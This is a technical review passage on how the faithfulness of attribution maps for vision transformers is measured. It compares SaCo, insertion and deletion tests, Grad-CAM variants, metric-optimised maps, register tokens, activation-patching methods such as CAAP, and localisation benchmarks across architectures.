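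SaCo uses the sizes of the scores but only the order of the probability drops. If removing the top group in the example lowered the probability by 0.399 instead of 0.2, the result would still be 0.4. With a drop of 0.401, it would be 1. Because SaCo removes one group at a time, it also underrates evidence that appears in more than one group. It still has to fill in the removed pixels, which makes the image abnormal, though less so when a tenth of the pixels are missing than when most are.

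*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) uses the same coefficient for a network that estimates a person's pulse from video, but replaces the drop in probability with the change in the predicted pulse signal. Faithfulness Correlation also compares scores with drops, but it has worked less well. Nishankar and colleagues found it almost uninformative.

Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, using ImageNet and two sets of small photographs. On four older removal measures, random maps scored about as well as many real methods and sometimes beat AttCAT and the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues. Integrated gradients ranked first on the three measures that remove the highest-scoring patches first, but last on the one that removes the lowest-scoring patches first. On SaCo, random maps consistently scored near zero and most real methods scored above zero.

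One example from Wu and colleagues suggests why random maps did so well. In a photo of a linnet, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9 for all three maps they compared, including a random one. Their random maps score each pixel separately, so removing 30% of the pixels scatters specks over every patch. This is the problem of isolated pixels again, and it would affect the older measures less if whole patches were removed. In the MRI study, where attention masking removed whole patches, random order did clearly worse than every method in the deletion test. The older measures therefore seem to have failed in Wu and colleagues' experiments at least partly because of the fill and the size of the removed pieces, and not only because the removal was cumulative.

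They also examined what makes attention maps more faithful. These are the average SaCo scores on ImageNet:

| | Attention alone | With gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Adding gradients helped much more than adding layers. Transformer-MM scored 0.46, the best of the ten methods. Grad-CAM scored only 0.11, below even last-layer attention.

The number of groups also affects the SaCo score. With 5 groups instead of 10, Transformer-MM scored 0.60 and AttCAT 0.32. With 20, both scored about 0.36. SaCo results are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of groups.

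### Why Grad-CAM does well in one study and badly in another

Grad-CAM was among the two best class-specific methods in the MRI study and among the worst in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different images, classifiers, tests and versions of Grad-CAM. Wu and colleagues follow the version that Chefer and colleagues built as a baseline, which uses the class token's attention in the last layer. Poolpol and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as treating the patch tokens as features. No study has changed these four factors one at a time to find out which matters most.

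The studies agree where the methods they test are more similar. Weighting rollout by gradients improved its score in both studies, from 0.413 to 0.336 in the MRI deletion test (lower is better) and from 0.25 to 0.46 on SaCo (higher is better), although the two gradient-weighted versions aren't identical.

Other comparisons don't settle the matter. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) agrees with the MRI study. On images of blood cells and breast ultrasound, it found that the most faithful maps came from Grad-CAM on a transformer pretrained with DINO, which needs no labels. But it compared Grad-CAM only with Gradient Attention Rollout.

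Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (*Learn to Rank*, 2026) compared nine methods for a ViT-B/16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found Grad-CAM the worst. Its deletion area was 0.286, compared with 0.186 for integrated gradients. Walker and colleagues use the name Grad-CAM for last-layer attention multiplied by its gradients. This version had the worst deletion score of the eight methods they tested on a ViT-B/16, but not the worst insertion score.

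*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports the poorest result, from a very small vision transformer. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.492, slightly worse than random order at 0.480, while rollout reached 0.221. The paper attributes this to using a method designed for convolutional networks on a transformer, but the explanation may be simpler. Grad-CAM was applied to the last encoder layer. If the code read that layer's output and the classifier used only the class token, every patch gradient was zero, and the resulting blank map would perform like a random one.

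Whether Grad-CAM is faithful on vision transformers depends on the implementation. A published ranking applies only to the one that was tested, so anyone who uses a different layer or different activations has to repeat the test.

### Maps that optimise the test

Researchers who judge maps by their insertion and deletion scores can also search directly for maps that score well. Walker and colleagues do this with Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), presented at ICLR 2025.

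MDA starts from a completely blurred image. It tries restoring different patches, keeps the one that raises the class probability most, and repeats this until the probability reaches 90% of its value on the original image. On a ViT-B/16, this took 48 of the 196 patches on average. To rank the remaining patches, it starts from a black image and repeatedly adds the patch that leaves the probability lowest, so the patches added first rank lowest. It then gives the patches scores that preserve this order and roughly follow the changes in probability.

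Trying every patch at every step would be slow, so MDA uses an existing attribution map to choose 28 candidates each time. It still takes about 13 seconds per image, compared with 0.014 seconds for Grad-CAM.

In Walker and colleagues' tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, MDA had an insertion score of 0.856. The best competitor was TIS, a method that measures the effect of removing many sets of tokens, at 0.761. But TIS was better on deletion, with 0.196 against 0.232. The reason becomes clear when MDA optimises one test at a time, as it did for 100 photographs:

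| MDA optimised for | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion only | **0.888** | 0.501 |
| Deletion only | 0.710 | **0.151** |
| Both | 0.864 | 0.259 |

The map with the best insertion score has a very bad deletion score, partly because the insertion test blurs patches while the deletion test blacks them out. The tests also measure different things. If either of two signs of disease is enough for the diagnosis, the insertion test can bring the prediction back by restoring one, but the deletion test has to remove both to eliminate it. A single ranking therefore can't always be the best for both tests.

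A good score from MDA shows that the selected patches are enough for the classifier, given the blur used. For example, restoring 48 patches to a blurred image might bring back 90% of the original probability. The search tests this directly, which no gradient method does. But the classifier may not rely on those patches when given the intact image. Another set might work equally well, and the search may have picked some patches because of how the classifier responds to half-blurred images.

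The score also stops being independent evidence that the map is faithful, because the search selected the map for that score. Walker and colleagues reply that MDA does well on tests it wasn't optimised for. But one of these tests, which removes patches and measures accuracy instead of probability, is too similar to deletion to be a strong check.

Changing the fill is a better check. Schinagl and colleagues tested MDA again, averaging each score over black, grey and blurred fills. TIS now beat MDA on both tests, with 0.638 against 0.611 for insertion and 0.142 against 0.156 for deletion. MDA lost its large lead in insertion but still beat most other methods, so its earlier results didn't depend entirely on one fill.

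Schinagl and colleagues optimise for the same tests, but they train a separate network to draw maps that score well on many images. During training, the network removes regions of varying size and position instead of single pixels, so that it can't learn to exploit tiny artefacts. The trained network takes only 0.016 seconds per image and scored 0.611 on insertion and 0.138 on deletion. Three extra training steps on the image being explained improved these scores to 0.649 and 0.122. They acknowledge that both tests are only proxies for explanation quality.

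Without the extra steps, this network predicts which regions will matter from what it learned on other images, and the classifier is never tested on altered versions of the image being explained. This can work well on average but fail on unusual images where the classifier depends on a watermark or a hospital label, and those are often the images people most want explained.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics. The survey also found that rankings from insertion, deletion, ROAR and a related test called ROAD often disagree. It is therefore safer to choose a method using one kind of removal and report its results using another, on images that weren't used to choose it.

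## When a patch's token carries information from elsewhere in the image

A deletion test removes parts of the image, but many of the importance maps it evaluates score tokens deep inside the network, after attention has moved information between positions. A high score at that depth measures the token's importance and is only a rough guide to the importance of the pixels at its position.

Suppose each token is a single number, 5 for patch A and 1 for patch B. An attention layer replaces B's token with 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, and the class score equals B's new token. Computed after the layer, gradient × token gives B a score of 4.2 and A a score of 0. Computed before the layer, with the attention weights held fixed, it gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 0.2. Both calculations are correct, but only the one before the layer shows that most of the evidence came from patch A.

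*Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) gives the name "feature alignment assumption" to the idea that a deep feature mostly reflects the pixels at its own position. The assumption usually holds in normally trained CNNs. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a CNN's filters rarely cover more than 7 by 7 positions, which limits how far information can travel in one layer. A vision transformer has no such limit, which they believe is the main reason a late-layer Grad-CAM map enlarged to the size of the image represents pixel importance poorly.

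Taking the gradient at the patch embeddings avoids the problem, because each embedding depends only on its own patch and backpropagation accounts for all the later mixing between tokens. But the gradient then has to pass through every block, which makes it noisier and more susceptible to the distortions that LibraGrad corrects.

A classifier designed to be explained can have the same problem. In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) drop the class token from the prediction and use a weighted sum of the last layer's patch tokens. The class score is then exactly a constant plus one term per token. They acknowledge that the region responsible for an influential token may still not be at the token's position, so they train a second network to trace such tokens back to input patches. However, one of its training losses is lower when the network matches each token to the patch at the token's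 own position, which pushes the network towards the answer the alignment assumption would have given.

### High-norm tokens and registers

In some vision transformers, a few patch tokens lose most of the information about their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them by measuring each token's norm (its length as a vector). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens were mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

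Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual tokens to find out what the tokens contained. The classifiers correctly predicted a token's position on the grid 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. But when they used one token to identify the type of aircraft in a photo, accuracy was 17.1% with a random ordinary token and 79.1% with a high-norm token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network identifies patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

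"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and are discarded at the output. Networks trained with registers had no high-norm patch tokens and much cleaner attention maps. Their accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

The classifier may use high-norm tokens, so an attribution method shouldn't hide them as if they were mistakes. A deep-layer map that highlights an empty patch of sky may correctly show that the classifier relies on that patch's token, even if the sky itself doesn't matter to the prediction.

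Registers don't make the remaining map complete, either. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that they move the concentrated attention out of the background without eliminating it. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured the consequences in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers by letting the class token in the last layer attend only to patches. What it gathered stayed close to the result from all tokens in the two smaller models, but not in the two larger ones. For one image in the largest model, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.009, so they were practically unrelated, although the attention map over the patches looked clean.

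A gradient map from the last block of such a model has the same gap, because the software drops the registers before drawing the grid. Comparing the registers' scores with the patches' scores before that step would show how much is missing. A map made at the patch embeddings is less affected, because any image information in the registers came from the patches.

### What causes the high norms

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that the high norms in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 appear after the feedforward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the affected positions. They could move a high-norm token to any patch by copying these neurons' highest activation there and setting the neurons to zero everywhere else. Moving it to an extra, untrained token outside the image left accuracy unchanged, but switching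 the neurons off altogether lowered accuracy by about 20%. Accuracy therefore depends on having the high-norm token, but the token doesn't have to be at any particular patch.

This explains how a trained network produces the tokens, but not why training leads to them. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of the original findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but they also found high-norm tokens in small models from other families, so size isn't the full explanation. A token can also attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, as they found in DINOv2-L. They consider the cause an open question.

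The starting weights seem to affect how much attention goes to high-norm tokens. *Procedural Core* (2026) tests a different way of initialising a vision transformer, and the peak share of attention going to these tokens fell from 50.4% to 17.7%. Shuffling the value and output weights before training brought the usual behaviour back, but shuffling the query and key weights didn't.

Another possible cause is the backward pass during training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, studied language models, where the first token usually attracts a lot of attention. Attention weights carry values forward, but they also carry gradients back. If token i attends to token j with weight aᵢⱼ, and Gᵢ is the gradient at token i's attention output, the gradient at token j's value is

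Σᵢ aᵢⱼ Gᵢ

A token that many others attend to collects gradient from all of them. At the input to attention, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. The normalisation step before attention divides by the token's size, so a large norm shrinks this gradient before it travels further back. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why networks learn large norms. When the team weakened the gradients directly, the large norms mostly disappeared but the concentrated attention remained.

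Nobody has shown that the same explanation holds for vision transformers, but the formula applies to any attention layer. A map of gradient lengths taken just after a LayerNorm will therefore tend to be bright at tokens that receive a lot of attention, whatever their patches show.

Researchers also disagree about what high-norm tokens contain. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, associate them with texture and background. Removing the five most active features learned from these tokens changed the network's representation by only 0.31%. But they studied one layer of DINOv2-small, which Baxevanakis and colleagues found to have no real outliers. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, a method that selects tokens even when a network has no outliers. Their result is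 therefore weak evidence about the high-norm tokens in larger models.

### Masking the patches most similar to the class token

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (February 2026), Shi, Yu and Yang reported an experiment that separates a token's content from its patch's importance. They gave each image patch a "patch score", the cosine similarity between its final token and the final class token. They then masked patches in the images given to a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and measured its accuracy again.

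Masking the highest-scoring patches, even up to 70% of the image, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches instead cut accuracy by up to 60% when 70% of the image was masked. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background.

Shi and colleagues call this "lazy aggregation" and say that the network uses background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. The network may use the background tokens this way, but it can't be relying on the background pixels, since the classifier did just as well without them. The likely explanation, which they also give, is that information about the object spreads into the background tokens. In support of this, limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the share of images whose highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's bounding box from 50.1% to 59.8%,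 although it also lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Registers removed the high norms from a supervised ViT, but the highest-scoring patch didn't fall inside the box more often. It did so in 41.5% of images, compared with 42.7% before. So information can spread to the background without producing tokens with unusually large norms.

These patch scores measure association with the class token and are not gradients. In a classifier that uses only the class token, the final patch tokens don't affect the output, so their similarity to the class token can't show how much the classifier used them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gradient maps rank patches in reverse order of importance. In Mehri and colleagues' deletion test on a ViT-B, even uncorrected gradient × input did better than random order.

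The result is most worrying for the version of Grad-CAM that weights every patch token by the class token's gradient, because it can give a high score to a background token that contains a copy of information about the object. Other deep-layer maps could have this problem to a lesser degree. Masking a map's highest-scoring patches in the input image directly checks for this. If the prediction hardly changes, the map may show where the network stores its evidence instead of where the evidence came from, though redundant evidence could produce the same result.

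### Activation patching and attribution patching

Another way to find out what a token contributes is to move it into a different computation. Activation patching does this with two inputs, a source and a target. (The "patching" means replacing activations and has nothing to do with image patches.) The procedure is:

1. Run the network on both inputs and save the activations.
2. Run it on the target again, but replace chosen activations with those from the source.
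3. Let the rest of the computation continue, and see how the class score changes.

Replacing the target activation h′ with the source activation h from the same place has the effect S(h) − S(h′), with everything else in the target run left to respond normally. This effect is measured without a linear approximation. But each replacement needs its own run, so testing every patch token separately at each layer takes 2,352 runs in a network with 12 layers and 196 patches.

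Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one gradient:

S(h) − S(h′) ≈ (h − h′) · ∇S(h′)

The gradient comes from the target run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimates for every token in every layer. The formula is the same as gradient × (embedding − reference), applied to a deeper layer with the gradient taken at the reference. It has the same weakness. If S = h², with h′ = 0 and h = 3, the real change is 9, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at h′ is 0.

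### CAAP

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAAP, a method that uses activation patching to make attribution maps. For each patch, CAAP copies the activations of that patch and its immediate neighbours, a 3 by 3 square, from the original image's computation into that of a blank image, white by default. It does this in the first two thirds of the network's layers (the first 16 of 24). The copied tokens and the class token then continue through the remaining layers, and the resulting class score is the patch's score.

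The tokens at all other positions keep the values they had for the blank image, so information from the photo can reach the class token only from the copied tokens. To avoid a separate run for every patch, the software gives each patch its own class token and processes them all together, with a mask that keeps them from affecting one another.

Copying activations in only the first two thirds of the layers is a compromise. In early layers, tokens mostly attend to other tokens from the same object, which builds up evidence for the class. In later layers, they attend more to the background. Izadi and colleagues found that stopping after the first few layers transferred too little evidence, while copying activations in every layer made the maps less faithful.

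CAAP was tested on 500 ImageNet images. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percentage points, and higher is better. IxG+ sums gradient × token over layers, and Libra IxG+ adds LibraGrad's corrections. The second row is a control that copies the 3 by 3 square of pixels into a blank image instead of activations.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
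| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAAP | **30.8** | **41.5** | **37.0** | 33.3 |
| Pixels copied into a blank image | 13.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | **35.8** |
| IxG+ | −5.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 12.9 |

(For the pixel control, Izadi and colleagues print smaller differences, such as 10.6 for ViT-L/16, but these don't match their own insertion and deletion areas. The values here come from subtracting those areas.)

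CAAP is clearly ahead on three of the four networks. Libra IxG+ leads by 2.5 points on DeiT3-L, but this ranking is uncertain. CAAP scored 36.9 on the same network in a separate comparison with wider error margins.

On ViT-L/16, the corrections to the gradient improve IxG+ by about 25 points, far more than CAAP's 9-point lead over Grad-CAM. Someone who has only tried uncorrected gradients shouldn't conclude from this table that gradients in general are useless.

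The pixel control also does better than the printed differences suggest. Copying activations instead of pixels adds 17 points on ViT-L/16 but only 2 on DeiT3-L. Part of CAAP's success therefore comes from testing 3 by 3 squares in a blank setting, which doesn't require access to the network's activations. The size of the square also matters, since copying single tokens gave the worst results of the four shapes tested.

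### Whether a patch is enough or needed

CAAP measures whether a small group of tokens is enough to produce a high class score when the rest of the image is blank. This is a different question from whether the classifier needs those tokens when it sees the whole image. Two functions of two inputs show the difference, with both inputs at 1 in the image and 0 in the blank:

| Function | Effect of adding x₁ to the blank | Effect of removing x₁ from the image |
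| --- | --- | --- |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂), where either input is enough | 1 | 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂), where both are needed | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the scan with two signs of disease. Adding either sign to a blank image gives that sign full credit. This is useful for finding all the evidence, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether covering that sign would change the diagnosis. In the second row, the classifier needs both inputs, but adding them one at a time gives neither any credit.

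Izadi and colleagues reply that the copied activations come from the full image, so they already reflect interactions between patches. This helps with the second row if x₁'s token already contains information about x₂. If information about the two is combined only in the class token, the score is still zero.

CAAP's good deletion results don't answer the objection. On ViT-L/16, its deletion area was 5.9 points better than the next best method's in the main comparison, while its lead on insertion was only 1.6 points. But the deletion test removes patches cumulatively, so a method that ranks two interchangeable patches at the top will do well. The result shows that the top patches are important as a group, but not that the classifier needs each one.

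The corresponding test of whether a patch is necessary copies the blank image's activations into the photo's computation and measures how far the class score falls. The copying has to start at the first layer, because by later layers other tokens will already have picked up information from the patch, and replacing only its own token will understate its effect. Izadi and colleagues tested a pixel version, which removes one 3 by 3 square at a time. It scored only 10.9 on ViT-L/16, probably in part because other patches often contain the same evidence.

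CAAP can also give a high score to a background token that has absorbed information about the object, because it copies activations from a run on the full photo. Stopping at two thirds of the layers limits this but doesn't prevent it. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, high-norm tokens appear after layer 6 of 12, and CAAP would copy activations up to layer 8. Comparing CAAP's map with the pixel control can help find such cases. If a patch scores highly when its activations are copied but not when its pixels are, the evidence may have come from elsewhere in the image.

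## Checking maps against object outlines, across architectures

Patch-removal tests compare a map with the classifier's behaviour. Many papers also compare maps with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects in an image. These comparisons need no altered images, but they only measure how well a map matches the objects' locations.

### The Pointing Game and its energy version

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Pointing Game for CNNs. It tests a map made for a class that appears in the image. The map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise. The 15-pixel margin is there so that coarse maps are compared fairly. The final score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

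A method can score well without using the image. When Zhang and colleagues tested methods against boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on one of their networks. On MS COCO, where the test used outlines and many photographs show several kinds of object, always pointing at the centre scored only 27.7%.

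The Pointing Game ignores everything except the peak. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, therefore measure how much of the whole map lies inside the box:

energy share = (sum of scores inside) / (sum of all scores)

If four patches score 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the object covers the first and third, the peak is a hit and the energy share is (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. Wang and colleagues left out images where the object fills more than half the picture, and they note that outlines would be more accurate than boxes.

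The energy share makes sense only if no score is negative. With a score of 5 inside the outline and −3 outside, the share would be 5/2 = 2.5. Taking absolute values first keeps the share between 0 and 1, but it penalises signed maps for showing evidence against a class. If a map for "elephant" correctly gives a neighbouring zebra strongly negative scores, those scores count as energy in the wrong place.

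Min-max scaling also changes the share of the total score that falls inside the object outline. If one patch inside has a score of 3 and three patches outside have scores of 2, 2 and 1, the share is 3/8 = 0.375. After scaling, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the share is 0.5.

### Why a hit doesn't show faithfulness

In one of Zhang and colleagues' failure cases, the network's map for a sink focused on the faucet, because the two often appear together. This is a failure if the goal is to find the sink. But if the classifier recognises sinks by their faucets, the map correctly shows what the classifier used, and a map that covered the sink instead would be wrong.

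*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a well-known collection of brain scans in which information outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type. Moving more of a heatmap onto the tumour therefore doesn't show that the map has become more accurate about the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classes the Pointing Game as a measure of plausibility, and the energy version belongs in the same category.

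A map can also score well for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In the HiLRP paper by Nishankar and colleagues, a fixed central blob comes close to the maximum Pointing Game score on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with pixel-level object outlines.

Gairola and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing on a grid of images from different classes. This test doesn't penalise a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, since the snow belongs to the husky's image. Wróbel and colleagues use a grid test alongside the energy version. However, a vision transformer processes the whole grid at once, so tokens in one image can pick up information from another.

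### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues compares maps across architectures. It runs 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet-S images:

- six based on gradients: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad (the variance of the gradient over noisy copies) and GradientSHAP
- Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++
- attention rollout and AttnLRP, on ViT-B/16 only
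- three that alter the image and watch the output: occlusion, RISE and LIME

The eight networks are a CNN (ResNet-50), ViT-B/16 and six newer designs. Swin-B computes attention within windows, PVT-v2 shrinks the set of keys and values, and MaxViT-S alternates between local and image-wide attention. MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolutions. The two EfficientViT models use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a product that takes less compute.

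Every map explains the predicted class. Before testing a map, the benchmark takes the absolute values of its scores and applies min-max scaling. Grad-CAM uses activations from F1 in the last block of ViT-B/16 and from the final feature map of the other networks.

The box column below is the share of images where the map's peak fell inside the object's bounding box. The energy columns use the object's exact outline.

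| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | **0.58** | **0.58** |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | **0.56** | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | **0.51** | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | **0.53** |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | **0.60** | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | **0.55** | **0.55** |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | **0.54** |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | **0.57** |
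| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The average box covers 59% of the image, so a random point lands in the box about 60% of the time. The average outline covers only 18%, so more than two thirds of the boxed area is background. Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B shows only that its peak always fell inside a large central rectangle. About half of the map's energy lies outside the object.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's lead on the box test is largely an artefact, since VarGrad matches or beats it on five of the eight networks when outlines are used. Their conclusion is fair for the average over all eight, but Grad-CAM still leads VarGrad by 0.16 on ViT-B/16. The energy test also puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. Swin-B's final feature map has only 7 by 7 positions, and enlarging it to image size spreads the scores past any outline, even if the right positions score highest.

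Among the other methods on ViT-B/16, LIME scored 0.87 on the box test, SmoothGrad 0.85 and AttnLRP 0.83. The plain gradient (0.65), gradient × input (0.64) and rollout (0.64) were barely better than a random point, and Grad-CAM++ was worse, at 0.49. SmoothGrad had the best average rank across the networks, but its lead was statistically significant only over the plain gradient and gradient × input.

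### Whether rankings carry over

To measure how well rankings transfer between networks, Nishankar and colleagues computed the rank correlation for every pair. The average was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is expected for random ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17.

This probably understates how well rankings transfer to an ordinary vision transformer. On ResNet-50, eight methods score 0.92 or more on the box test, so their order depends on tiny differences. The energy test separates the methods more, but covers only six of them. Their published energy scores have a rank correlation of 0.82 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but −0.09 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Most of the failure to transfer is therefore to EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention.

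It is unclear why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The benchmark's explanation is that linear attention lets every position take in information from the whole image, which makes the final features more uniform across positions. On 20 images, these features varied about half as much across positions as Swin's. But ViT-B/16 also mixes information across the whole image, and its Grad-CAM peak lands in the object's box 93% of the time.

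In the HiLRP paper, which has the same lead author, Nishankar and colleagues give a different reason, that linear attention leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. The August benchmark contradicts this, because its team checked the network and found a 7 by 7 map. The benchmark is more convincing, because linear attention still produces one vector per position, and both papers print Grad-CAM scores for EfficientViT, which would be hard to compute without a map.

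### Why Grad-CAM++ is unstable

The benchmark measures stability with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in a map over three slightly altered copies of the image, so lower scores are better. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 1.9 and Grad-CAM++ scored 17.2, while on ResNet-50 they scored 0.27 and 0.19. Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps are nearly flat, so there is little in them to change.

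Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient. Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and multiplies the one at position i by a coefficient:

cᵢ = S″ᵢ / (2S″ᵢ + S‴ᵢ Σⱼ Aⱼ)

Here S″ᵢ and S‴ᵢ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the channel's activation at position i, and Σⱼ Aⱼ is the channel's total over all positions. The denominator can pass through zero. If S″ᵢ is 1, the coefficient is 10 when the other term in the denominator is −1.9, 100 when it is −1.99, and −100 when it is −2.01. A tiny change to the image can therefore give one channel a huge weight or reverse the weight's sign.

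Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens under image-wide attention because the sum includes many terms of mixed sign, which can cancel S″ᵢ. They expect local attention to produce fewer terms and make cancellation in the denominator less likely. As evidence, they note that the two methods are almost equally stable on Swin-B (0.204 and 0.206) and PVT-v2 (0.182 and 0.174).

The division by a number near zero is a plausible cause, but the link to image-wide attention is weaker. In the formula, S‴ᵢ is the same for every term of the sum, so mixed signs must come from the activations, and token activations can be negative in Swin too. Each token in PVT-v2 also attends to the whole image, through a smaller set of keys and values, yet Grad-CAM++ is stable on that model.

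The choice of layer may matter more. On ViT-B/16, the activations come from before the last attention step, so the class score depends on them through a softmax. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, they come from the final feature map, after all the attention. The choice of layer doesn't explain the result on MaxViT-S, where Grad-CAM++ produced constant, unusable maps for 78 of 100 images even though the activations also come from the final map.

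A repeat on 100 images confirmed the instability on ViT-B/16 and showed that extreme cases dominate the average. Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523. Grad-CAM's mean was 0.27 instead of 1.9, due to differences in the software and layer, according to the benchmark. The exact averages are therefore not very informative, but the two methods' medians still differ by a factor of about eight.

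Grad-CAM++ doesn't fail on every vision transformer. In the energy-style test used by *The Weighting Game* (2022), it did very well on ViT-B/32, which has the same kind of attention but larger patches.

### What Faithfulness Correlation picks up

Faithfulness Correlation is the benchmark's attempt to test maps against the classifier. It replaces a random set Q of pixels, records how far the output drops, and repeats this for many sets. The result for one image is

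correlation, over the sets Q, between Σ_{i in Q} rᵢ and S(x) − S(x with Q replaced)

where rᵢ is the score of pixel i. A faithful map should give high totals to the sets whose removal hurts most.

In the benchmark, as in the HiLRP paper, all the averages were close to zero. A test for differences between the methods gave p = 0.57, so there is no evidence that the measure can distinguish them. The averages were just as close to zero on ResNet-50, and deletion tests do find large drops on vision transformers. Both results count against the HiLRP paper's explanation, that modern vision transformers are so robust that removing an important region hardly affects the output.

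The settings are a more likely cause. Each of the 20 sets contains 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about one pixel per patch of a ViT-B/16. Replacing so few scattered pixels probably changes the model's output very little, and most maps give random sets of that size similar total scores. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically vary by 1/√19 ≈ 0.23, almost exactly the variation the benchmark found between images. Šula used groups of 20 whole patches and found much higher correlations for Transformer-MM, which also suggests that the size of the removed pieces matters.

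The benchmark includes a related measure, Faithfulness Estimate, which removes 448 pixels at a time. It separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correcting for the five metrics tested (p = 0.055). Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

The last two metrics, sparseness and computation time, are poor measures of quality. Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is. LIME's maps were the most concentrated on seven of the eight networks, but Nishankar and colleagues warn that sparseness partly depends on a map's resolution. Most gradient and CAM methods took 20 to 40 milliseconds per image, while integrated gradients took 0.48 seconds and occlusion took 11 seconds. Small differences in speed aren't reliable, because the table of times lists SmoothGrad as faster than computing a single gradient, even though SmoothGrad averages many of them.

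### How far to trust the benchmark's numbers

Nishankar and colleagues used one random seed, and their networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters. A difference between two networks may therefore come from size as much as architecture, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the direction of each failure.

The number of images is also in doubt. The benchmark reports using 1,000 images for every metric. The HiLRP paper gives the same Grad-CAM scores but reports using 100 images for the full grid and 1,000 only for the main localisation comparisons. In the benchmark, all 33 box scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. This pattern would be extremely unlikely with 1,000.

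The Faithfulness Correlation averages suggest the same thing. Across the 11 methods that run on every network, their typical size is 0.031. Chance alone would give about 0.033 with 50 images but 0.007 with 1,000. At least some of the tables probably come from a smaller run than the text describes.

With 1,000 images, Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is clearly worse than a random point. With 100, the margin of error is about 0.10 either way, so the difference could be chance. Grad-CAM's poor energy score on that model and its very low agreement with Shapley values in the HiLRP paper are better evidence that it fails.

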